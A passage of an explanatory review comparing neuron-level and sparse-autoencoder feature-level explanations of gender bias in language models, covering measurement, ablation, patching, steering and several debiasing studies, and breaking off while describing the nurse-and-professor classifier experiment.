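# Gender bias in language models: neuron-level and feature-level explanations compared

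## Neurons, features and the claim to be tested

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The nurse said that", many models give "she" a higher probability than "he", although the sentence does not indicate the nurse's gender. After "The mechanic said that", they tend to give "he" the higher probability. This form of gender bias is convenient to study because researchers can measure it by comparing two probabilities.

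Researchers who want to explain the bias from inside the model look for the parts that produce it. Some study neurons, which are part of the model, while others study features, which a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from the model's activations. Either approach can lead to the claim that "this unit causes the bias", but that claim is ambiguous. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal work on interpretability, notes that researchers often leave the basic causal units of their explanations undefined.

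### Stereotypical and factual gender

A language model that continues "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" is using factual gender, which is part of the meaning of "sister". If it continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she", it is using stereotypical gender, a guess based on a social association that can differ between cultures and change over time. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes both kinds of sentence.

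Models respond to both a word's gendered meaning and gender stereotypes, but more strongly to meaning. On Veloso and Schütze's factual test prompts, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected gendered word an average probability of 91%. On the stereotypical prompts, it gave the stereotypical word an average probability of 68%.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, used a regression to separate the effects of stereotype and factual gender. They gave models prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he". Each profession had two scores between −1 (female) and +1 (male), one for its stereotype and one for its factual gender, and the regression estimated how much each score affected the difference. For Llama 3 8B, the weights were 0.262 for stereotype and 0.333 for factual gender. Two Llama 2 models gave a similar ratio,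 so in all three models stereotype had about three quarters of the effect of factual gender. All three also slightly favoured "he" regardless of profession.

Anyone removing the stereotype has reason to preserve the model's information about factual gender. "The king laughed because" should still lead to "he", and a chatbot should keep using the pronouns a user has given. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that a model that has lost the distinction cannot answer a question about the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Translation into German or Czech requires information about gender in nearly every sentence because both languages mark it in their grammar.

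### The bias gap

For a single prompt, the log-odds of "she" against "he" is log p(she) − log p(he), which is positive when "she" is more probable and negative when "he" is. The bias gap is the average log-odds after female-stereotyped occupations minus the average after male-stereotyped ones. The subtraction cancels any general preference for "he", so the gap measures only the preference that depends on the occupation.

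Some papers report logits instead, the raw scores that a model computes before it turns them into probabilities. For this purpose they are the same thing. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a normalising term, and that term is identical for every token after a given prompt:

log p(she) − log p(he) = (logit of she − N) − (logit of he − N) = logit of she − logit of he

Log-odds also remain sensitive when one pronoun dominates, whereas the plain difference of probabilities flattens out. For example, moving the log-odds from 4 to 5 raises the dominant pronoun's share of the two pronouns' combined probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%, so the difference of probabilities barely changes.

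An invented model, with made-up numbers, makes this concrete.

| Prompts given to the invented model | Average log p(she) − log p(he) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped occupations | +1.2 | |
| Male-stereotyped occupations | −1.6 | 2.8 (bias gap) |
| "the woman" | +4.0 | |
| "the man" | −4.0 | 8.0 (factual gap) |

In the invented model, log-odds of +1.2 make "she" about 3.3 times as probable as "he", and log-odds of −1.6 make "he" about five times as probable as "she". The midpoint of these two occupational averages is −0.2, which is the model's general lean towards "he". Adding 0.2 to both averages would remove this lean but leave the bias gap at 2.8. The factual gap is nearly three times as large, as it should be in a model that handles "woman" and "man" competently.

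### Neurons, and why one neuron does several things

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries forward a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The layers contain attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on one token at a time. Leaving out details, an MLP computes

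MLP(h) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · h)

where h is the state it receives. The matrix W₁ turns h into the list of numbers that makes up the block's hidden layer, σ applies the same non-linear function to each number in the list, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

A neuron is one number in that hidden layer. Its row of W₁ determines which states make it active. The neuron contributes its column of W₂ multiplied by its activation, so a neuron with activation 3 adds three times its column.

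These coordinates are special because the function σ acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate all its coordinates, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, including those of the residual stream. A comparison between "neurons" and features therefore depends on which definition is used.

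Even true MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction in activation space rather than its own neuron. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, a property that is present also registers faintly as others. This interference seldom does harm if most properties are absent most of the time.

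Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one. The practical worry for gender bias applies even if the hypothesis is wrong, because a neuron that is active on "nurse" may also be active on text unrelated to gender, and switching it off removes its contribution to both.

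### Features and the sparse autoencoder

If the meaningful directions do not line up with neurons, one can try to learn them. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, it rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the model's own vector at one place and one token, such as the residual stream after a given layer. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, and the sum runs over all the features. Feature i has a decoder direction vᵢ, which is a fixed unit vector in the same space as x, and an activation fᵢ(x), which measures how strongly that direction is present. On any given token, most features have an activation of zero. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce.

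An encoder computes the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most activations at zero. The dictionary contains many more features than x has coordinates. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many, which gives 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-70M, where x has 512 coordinates.

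Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream lowered the score of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to finish words like "let's". The method is attractive because it can find units like this, with one apparent meaning and a sensible effect. But the same dictionary also contained features for apostrophes in other contexts, such as "won't", so a concept with one name may be split across several features. It can also be absorbed into a related one.

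In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x, and removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The model therefore uses some information that the dictionary doesn't capture, and part of a gender bias could lie there too. To remove only feature i, one subtracts fᵢ(x)vᵢ from x, which leaves everything else, including the error term, unchanged. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature would remove the error term as well.

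A neuron is a quantity the model computes on its way to an answer, whereas a feature is part of a description fitted afterwards. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good reconstruction shows that the SAE is one workable description, but not that it is the only one.

### Ablation, patching, steering and attribution

*Ablation* sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average over some dataset and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for most activations, although for an SAE feature it means the feature is absent. Ablation can understate a unit's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when another component fails, and cite a study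 in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, leaving only the remaining 30% visible in the output.

*Patching* replaces an activation with the value it had on a different prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The mechanic said that", saves one unit's activation, runs the model on "The nurse said that" with the saved value in place, and measures how much the pronoun prediction changes. Because the prompts differ in little but the occupation, patching isolates the effect of that difference, whereas ablation removes everything the unit carries. Copying a value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the unit is enough to produce the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the unit is necessary for it. If either of two units is enough by itself, removing one changes nothing, so testing only by removing one unit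 at a time would miss both.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction d to the model's state h as the model runs, giving h + αd. The direction can be a feature's decoder direction, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out SAE research. The experimenter chooses α, which can fall outside the range that the feature reaches on ordinary text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead raises the feature's activation and passes the result through the decoder. As written, its formula also discards the error term.

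*Attribution* estimates what such an intervention would do, for use when there are too many units to try one by one. The effect to be estimated is the output measure with the unit set to a new value, minus the original output measure. The fastest estimate multiplies the gradient (how steeply the measure changes with the unit's activation) by the size of the proposed change, and Marks and colleagues compute it for every unit at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. This estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly with the activation, so it is inaccurate where the response is curved. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which reduce this error by accumulating the gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the actual input. The attributions then add up to the full difference in output between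 the baseline and the input. Marks and colleagues apply integrated gradients to internal activations, with ten points on the path; the faster estimate had been too low in the earliest parts of their model.

### Marker, lever and causal unit

"This feature causes the bias" can mean that the feature is a marker (its activation correlates with the bias), a lever (changing it changes the bias) or the causal unit (the model produces the bias through it). Researchers often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

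A *marker* is a unit that is active when the model shows the bias. The only evidence for a marker is its activation, which does not establish that the unit contributes to the bias. For instance, a feature that responds to hospital vocabulary might be active on "nurse" without affecting the pronoun. Joshi and colleagues place such evidence on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions of association below questions of intervention, and those below questions about what would have happened in a particular case.

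A unit is a *lever* if changing it changes the bias. Arad and colleagues found that markers and levers are often different features. They took 100 random features from each layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The first measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction promotes. The second measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it had almost no effect on the output until the steering was so strong that the model repeated "school" endlessly. A feature in a late layer steered text smoothly towards hair, although the tokens that activated it did not match the hair words it promoted.

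*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports a contrary result. The experimenters removed the test of causal effect from their pipeline for choosing features to steer with, and steering worked nearly as well as before, which surprised them. This suggests that a well-chosen feature that tracks a concept will often also affect the model's output. That tendency is of limited use to someone studying one particular feature, who can simply test its causal effect.

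A *causal unit* carries most of an effect, carries it selectively, and keeps that role when the prompts and the dictionary change. A lever can fall well short of this standard. The clearest example comes from outside gender bias. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined an SAE feature that other researchers had linked to a model admitting that it does not know something. The feature separated known from unknown names reasonably well, and strong steering raised the rate of such admissions from 33% to 79%. But setting the feature at a single token to a high value that it reaches on ordinary text changed the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Copying the feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown names reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in one direction and removed 7% in the other, and neither effect was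 distinguishable from zero.

The test can detect large effects. Che and Li ran it on a set of 147 features, from Marks and colleagues, that help a small model choose between singular and plural verbs. The copied values accounted for about 95% of the natural difference in both directions. This result applies to the whole set and is little evidence about any one feature. Testing features one at a time can also miss effects that they have together. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that suppressing any one of three features in a small Qwen model left its recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three reduced them to placeholder text.

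What a developer can do with a unit depends on which claim holds. A marker is good enough for monitoring, since it flags prompts where a stereotype may be influencing the model. A lever lets a developer push the output towards balance, but the push may work by a route the model does not normally use and leave the computation behind the bias in place. Deleting the unit to remove the bias makes sense only if it is the causal unit. Deleting a mere marker leaves the bias unchanged. If the unit carries both factual and stereotypical gender, the model loses its knowledge that "sister" is female along with its stereotype about "nurse". Veloso and Schütze found that this can happen with neurons.

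In the invented model, the suspected cause of the bias is a single SAE feature, F. To be a marker, F has to be more active after one group of occupations than after the other, on prompts that otherwise match. To be a lever, it has to change the log-odds of "she" against "he" when its activation changes. For F to be the cause of the bias, ablating it should also remove most of the invented bias gap of 2.8 and leave the factual gap close to 8.0. The same should happen on new sentences and with a feature found in a newly trained dictionary. If both gaps shrank in the same proportion, F would be a feature for gender in general, and it would be wrong to call it the cause of the stereotype.

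## Tracing gender bias to neurons

To trace a gender bias to neurons, researchers choose pairs of prompts that differ only in an occupation or a gendered word. They score every neuron by how much it contributes to the difference between the model's answers. Then they edit the few highest-scoring neurons, usually by setting them to zero, and measure the bias again. Studies differ mainly in how they compute the score, and two scoring methods applied to the same model can select different neurons in different layers.

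### Early work on GPT-2 and an LSTM

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach in a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 models. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them also affects the original illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change of prompt takes the place of the drug, and a neuron takes the place of the aspirin.

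For "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues measured bias as the ratio y = p(he) / p(she). In their worked example "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rises to 13.1. Three quantities follow for any neuron:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, neuron held at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse) − 1

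indirect effect = y(nurse, neuron set to its "man" value) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The ratio itself is about 93.6, which is a log-odds shift of about 4.54 from "she" towards "he". Patching that one neuron measures the indirect effect.

Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small the average total effect was about 112, compared with 0.12 in a model of the same size with random weights, so the bias comes from training. Patching a tiny fraction of the neurons had as large an effect as patching all of them. On a separate set of sentences, 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of all 144.

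Most of those neurons were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer, which makes the result less informative than it sounds. An embedding is the model's initial vector for a word, so replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, and is guaranteed to have a large effect. These "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

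The swap also mixes stereotype with factual gender. In the hypothetical model, the average log-odds are +1.2 after female-stereotyped occupations and −4.0 after "the man", so the swap shifts them by 5.2. Switching to a male-stereotyped occupation would shift them by only 2.8, which is the bias gap. The remaining 2.4 arises because "man" is male by definition. A neuron could therefore have a large indirect effect even if it carries only factual gender.

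A year later, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looked for groups of neurons that work together. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network of the kind that transformers have since displaced, with 1,300 hidden units. Checking every combination of up to four units would have taken more than 10¹² evaluations, so they used gradient descent to choose the units. It learned a mask m, which is 1 for each unit to replace and 0 for the rest, together with the replacement values b:

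new h = (1 − m) · h + m · b

Training favoured replacements that reversed which pronoun was more likely, and penalised replacing more units or changing the model's other predictions. On prompts such as "The economist laughed because", replacing an average of 5.7 units at the occupation word flipped the pronoun in 95.8% of cases.

A handful of units can therefore control the pronoun, but this is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from. Most of the learned values were at or near +1 or −1, the limits of what an LSTM unit can hold, and ordinary text may rarely produce them. A uniform push towards one pronoun would also increase the number of flips, but it could leave the gap between nurses and mechanics as wide as before. In all ten runs the method chose the same three units, plus some of seven others, which varied between runs. One of the three received almost the same value whether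 the aim was "he" (−1.00) or "she" (−0.89), so it cannot be a simple switch between the two.

### Comparative neuron analysis

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, moved the search to true MLP neurons in a larger model, mainly Meta's Llama-7B. They developed the method to study sums and then applied it to gender. They converted the model's state h into next-word probabilities with and without a neuron's contribution, which is its activation a times its column v:

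importance = log p(w | h + a·v) − log p(w | h)

Here w is the word to explain, such as "nurse". Computing the score doesn't require running the model again for each neuron, which matters when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Yu and Ananiadou computed each neuron's score after the prompts "A woman works as a" and "A man works as a", then ranked the neurons by the difference between the two scores.

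One of the neurons they found, in layer 19, promotes the words "nurse", "secretary", "typing" and "reception". Its activation, which they call its coefficient, was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". They describe this as proof that the neuron contains gender bias. The contrast alone shows only that the neuron's activation varies with the gender in the prompt. The words it promotes suggest that it also contributes to biased output, but establishing that requires editing the neuron and checking whether the output changes.

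Yu and Ananiadou edited Llama-7B using 32 professions and four prompt templates. They set the parameters of the 18 most important neurons, about 0.005% of the model's MLP neurons, to zero. The average difference in a profession's log-probability between the two genders fell from 1.26 to 0.81, a reduction of 35.7%. Bias towards women fell from 1.45 to 1.04, and bias towards men from 1.08 to 0.59.

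This is a large effect for so few neurons, although nearly two thirds of the bias remained. The measure is the probability of a profession given a gender, which is the reverse of the bias gap, so an edit that reduces one may not reduce the other. Yu and Ananiadou appear to have measured the drop on the same professions they used to choose the neurons, and they report no test of factual gender or other abilities after this edit. A neuron that promotes "nurse" and "reception" presumably also helps the model name those jobs when the context calls for them, and zeroing it would remove that help.

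### Gender neurons and general neurons

The damage such edits can do is a central subject of Yu and Ananiadou's (2025) follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*. They first tested two prompts on Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among possible next words and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th. They then scored neurons in two stages, counting coordinates inside attention heads as neurons too. The first stage identified neurons that directly raise the probability of the predicted word, mostly in deep layers, and the second identified earlier neurons whose output activates those.

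The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou call *gender neurons* have activations that change sign depending on the occupation in the prompt. One of them, in an attention head in layer 18, had an activation of 0.38 after "guard" and −0.41 after "nurse". It promotes words like "himself" and "gentleman" when its activation is positive, and words like "herself" and "actress" when it is negative. In their account, "nurse" activates neurons in lower MLP layers, attention carries the information to the end of the prompt, and deeper neurons there raise the probability of "woman".

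The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou call *general neurons* are in the earliest layers and are strongly active on the marker that opens every input. Masking two of them lowered accuracy on a reading test from 63.5% to 31.5% and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%. Yet both ranked among the ten most important neurons for gender bias, even with scores averaged over 1,000 prompts.

The opening marker comes before "nurse", and in a left-to-right model a token's state cannot depend on later tokens. The general neurons therefore have identical activations at the marker whether the occupation is nurse or guard, so they cannot carry the difference between the two prompts, although the rest of the computation depends on them. They ranked high because the score measured how much a neuron contributes to the word "woman" or "man", and neurons that the model needs to predict any common word also contribute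 to these two. Comparing activations at the marker across the two prompts would have ruled them out.

Yu and Ananiadou's editing method starts with 150 high-scoring neurons and discards those that matter mainly at the opening marker. It then masks the remaining neurons one at a time, measures how gender bias and arithmetic performance change, and selects 50 to edit. The table compares this method with others on Llama-7B. The StereoSet score is higher when a model prefers sensible sentences to nonsense and does not prefer stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, and the ideal score is 100. The WinoGender figure is a gap between paired sentences, so lower is better.

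| Change to Llama-7B | StereoSet score | WinoGender gap | Reading accuracy (%) | Arithmetic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Interpretable neuron editing | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| Edit the 50 neurons with the largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Edit the top 50 by the earlier two-stage score | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tune on reversed stereotypes | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

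The method preserved the model's abilities but closed only about 15% of the WinoGender gap. Fine-tuning closed about a third but made the model somewhat worse at reading. The model with the highest StereoSet score can no longer do arithmetic. The trade-off is starker in Vicuna-7B, where editing the neurons with the largest activations cut the WinoGender gap from 1.16 to 0.13 but also lowered accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense from 77.8% to 50.2%, the level of guessing. A fall in measured bias is therefore weak evidence of a good edit unless researchers also show that the model still works.

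None of the ability tests in this comparison covers factual gender. This is a serious omission because the gender neurons promote or suppress words such as "woman", "mother", "daughter" and "sister", so they seem to represent gender in general. Editing them could easily weaken the link between "sister" and "she", as Veloso and Schütze found when they ablated neurons.

### Social-bias neurons and the integrated-gap score

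A score for one word can pick up neurons that help with every word, so a natural remedy is to score the gap between two words. Yan Liu and colleagues did this in *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024). They worked with models that fill in a blank, and looked at MLP neurons at the position of the blank. Their score, integrated gap gradients, adapts integrated gradients to a difference between two answers:

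IG²(neuron) = a · ∫₀¹ (d/dx)[P(d₁ | x) − P(d₂ | x)] dt, with x = t·a

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, x rises from zero to a, and d₁ and d₂ are the competing answers, such as "women" and "men" in "___ are always too sensitive". Liu and colleagues call the highest-scoring neurons social-bias neurons.

For a single neuron on a single prompt, the integral equals the gap at the neuron's normal activation minus the gap with the neuron at zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron. It does not predict the effect of zeroing many neurons together, which may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

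*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) accepts that this approach worked on BERT, an early model trained to fill in missing words, but questions whether it carries over to modern language models. In a deep model, later layers transform and may suppress the contribution of a neuron in an early layer, so its individual effect on the output is marginal. The score also ignores relations across sentence pairs, such as the one between "driver" and "waiter".

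Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, adapted the score to three current chat models and compared it with activation probability entropy, which is based on how often a neuron is active on each kind of text, such as gender-biased, age-biased or neutral sentences. A neuron that is active almost only on one kind has low entropy and becomes a candidate. They chose neurons using pairs of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, set those neurons to zero, and measured bias on a separate set of questions in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

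| Model | Bias score before | After zeroing neurons chosen by entropy | After zeroing neurons chosen by integrated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The integrated-gap neurons mattered more than the entropy-selected ones in every model. The entropy score uses only activations, so it picks out neurons associated with bias, whether or not they influence it. The integrated gap estimates the effect of the same intervention that the experiment performs, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Even so, the effect carried over from sentence pairs to question answering, which is evidence that the neurons influence biased answers.

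It is less clear how much these results apply to gender, because the scores pool seven kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability. Gamboa and colleagues also found that neurons linked to gender, nationality and social class overlap most with those for other biases, so many "gender" neurons are probably not specific to gender. The bias score uses questions whose correct answer is "unknown", but a model that picked one of the two people at random would score zero. Llama's fall to 0.07 is therefore an improvement only if the edited model still understands the questions.

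### Feminine, masculine and neutral neurons

Most of this work treats gender as having two values. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) added a third category for neutral language, such as singular "they" or "firefighter". The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two sets of labelled sentences. One has 4,176 sentences built around adjectives with gendered associations. The other has 25,800 sentences, each with one gendered or neutral term and a matching pronoun.

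For each MLP neuron, You and colleagues compared one category with the other two on three measures: the standardised difference in average activation, the difference in the log-odds of being active, and the difference in average activation relative to the other categories. They assigned a neuron to a category if it scored highest there and passed fixed thresholds. The selected neurons typically made up less than 0.5% of the total.

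To test the neurons for each gender category, You and colleagues asked the model to rewrite sentences in a target gender while they switched off the neurons for the other two. They then counted feminine, masculine and neutral terms as a share of all words. The intervention succeeds if the target's share holds steady or rises and the other two fall. They tested two models on two datasets with three targets. Of these twelve combinations, all eight with a feminine or masculine target met this standard.

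Of the four neutral cases, only Qwen on the larger dataset did. When Llama's target was neutral language, the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 percentage points on the larger dataset and did not change on the smaller one. Early work on GPT-2 had a similar result. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "person" and measured "they", the effect was spread much more evenly across layers. They concluded that the model had no distinct, sparse representation of neutral reference. This may be partly because "they" is also an ordinary plural.

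Even the successful changes were mostly small. Keeping only Qwen's feminine neurons raised the share of feminine words on the larger dataset by 0.17 points, or roughly one extra feminine word in every 600 words. The largest increase, in Llama, was 0.89 points. Two other scoring methods produced much bigger shifts, but often in the wrong direction. When the target was feminine, both lowered Qwen's share of feminine words by about 4 points.

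Human judges saw a clearer benefit. Two annotators who did not know which outputs came from the edited model found the intended gender in 85–87% of the unedited model's rewrites and 94–99% of the edited model's. They disagreed about how the edit affected meaning. One judged that the edited model preserved it slightly more often, while the other judged that the rate fell from 93.4% to 85.9%.

The word counts are also sensitive to the thresholds. With a feminine target on the smaller dataset, the chosen settings raised feminine words by 0.07 points. When a neuron had to be active 10% of the time instead of 8%, feminine words fell by 0.10 points instead. The figures for the chosen settings match Qwen's main test result exactly, so You and colleagues may have tuned the thresholds on the same sentences they used for that test.

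Most of the sentences contain explicitly gendered words like "she" or "businesswoman", and the test counts such words in the output. The experiment therefore provides evidence about neurons involved in gendered wording, but it does not measure whether the same neurons cause a model to refer to a nurse as "she".

### The case for neurons and the case against

The main advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. Anyone with access to the weights can read and edit them without first training an SAE, and there is no reconstruction error that could leave out part of the bias. An edit is also exact and permanent, because setting a neuron's column of W₂ to zero removes its contribution for every future input without extra computation. Feature circuits are not clearly more compact either, since more recent work has found neuron circuits to be about as sparse.

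However, the neurons that researchers find tend to have mixed roles. The general neurons are the most mixed, but the gender neurons also appear to combine stereotype with factual gender. None of these studies isolates a single neuron that accounts for most of a bias. Zeroing 18 neurons reduced one measure of bias by about a third, and carefully editing 50 reduced another by about 15%.

Editing more of a model can reduce its bias further but damage its other abilities. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Code Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained different amounts of CodeGen-2B, a model that writes computer code. Their bias score measures how far the probabilities of "he" and "she" depart from estimates of the real share of men and women in each job. Retraining all the weights cut the score from 0.72 to 0.21, but the share of programming problems solved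 at the first attempt fell from 20.7% to 3.2%. Retraining only 15,480 selected weights cut the score to 0.36 and the success rate to 18.5%. Qin and colleagues call each of those weights a "neuron", although an MLP neuron has thousands of weights.

The most serious objection is that the result depends on the score used to pick the neurons. Vig and colleagues found the strongest neurons in the embeddings and first layer, and You and colleagues found most of Qwen's in the first six layers, but Gamboa and colleagues found theirs mostly in the deepest layers. Some of these findings may be compatible. If the route described by Yu and Ananiadou is right, early neurons matter at the word "nurse" and deep ones at the end of the prompt, so studies that look at different positions should find neurons in different layers.

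Even when the model and the sentences stay the same, the location of gender neurons can depend on the score used to identify them. On the smaller of their two datasets, You and colleagues found 90.8% of Qwen's gender neurons in the first six layers using their own score. Using an entropy score, they found 32.4% there and 41.9% in layers 16 to 25. Researchers who identify a model's "gender neurons" therefore have to show that the neurons keep their role under another score.

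## Tracing gender bias to SAE features

Neurons are poor targets for editing because they have mixed roles. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that ablating individual neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotyped output. It leaves for future work the hypothesis that suppressing SAE features would have a larger and cleaner effect.

Other researchers had already begun to remove features. They run the model with SAEs attached, score each feature by attribution, read the passages in which the top-scoring features are active, and ablate the features they judge to concern gender. The main example is SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues tested on a classifier that had learned to tell nurses from professors by their gender.

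### From activations to a list of features

Marks and colleagues replace a vector inside the running model with its SAE decomposition. The decomposition includes the error term, so the vector keeps its value, but experimenters can now change each feature's activation separately. In Pythia-70M, they did this at 19 places: the word embeddings, and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of the six layers. They trained each SAE on about two billion tokens. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, they used Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs.

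A biography has no matched partner from which to copy activations, so the attribution score estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero. Let m be the classifier's loss, which is −log of the probability it gives to the correct profession. The simplest estimate for feature i is

change in m ≈ (∂m/∂fᵢ) · (0 − fᵢ)

Suppose, for example, that a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.3. The gradient is −0.3, so removing the feature should raise the loss by (−0.3) · (−2) = 0.6, which would multiply the probability of the correct profession by about 0.55. Marks and colleagues computed the scores with integrated gradients and added up each feature's scores over all the tokens of a biography. They then averaged these totals over many biographies and kept the features with large averages, positive or negative.

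A large score means that the classifier depends on a feature. Someone has to inspect the feature to judge whether the classifier should depend on it. Marks and colleagues did this with Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages in which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. One Pythia feature is active on words related to women in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that is active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

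This step works only if people can make sense of the features or neurons involved. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia on a scale of 0 to 100. The 30 features that mattered most to the nurse-and-professor classifier averaged 81.5, and the top 30 neurons averaged 36.0. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

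Gemma's dictionaries contain features that are active mainly on the marker that opens every input. These can have a large effect on the output but have no evident meaning, so Marks and colleagues neither interpreted nor ablated them. The features resemble the general neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found at the same position in Llama-7B.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a gender feature. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to find features that reveal whether a user is male or female. It instructs the model to select strong and explicit indicators, such as pronouns, names and titles, and to exclude features with weak or indirect associations. That rule suits its purpose, but it could exclude a feature that is active on "nurse" and promotes "she", which a search for gender stereotypes should find.

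### Nurses and professors

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifiers only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Most methods for removing such a shortcut need some training examples that break it, such as male nurses, but SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples are available.

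Marks and colleagues built each classifier by averaging the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of each biography and fitting a logistic regression to the results. They trained only the regression and kept the language model fixed. In Gemma, many layers gave equally good results on the training pattern, so the researchers chose the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, to leave the most room for improvement.

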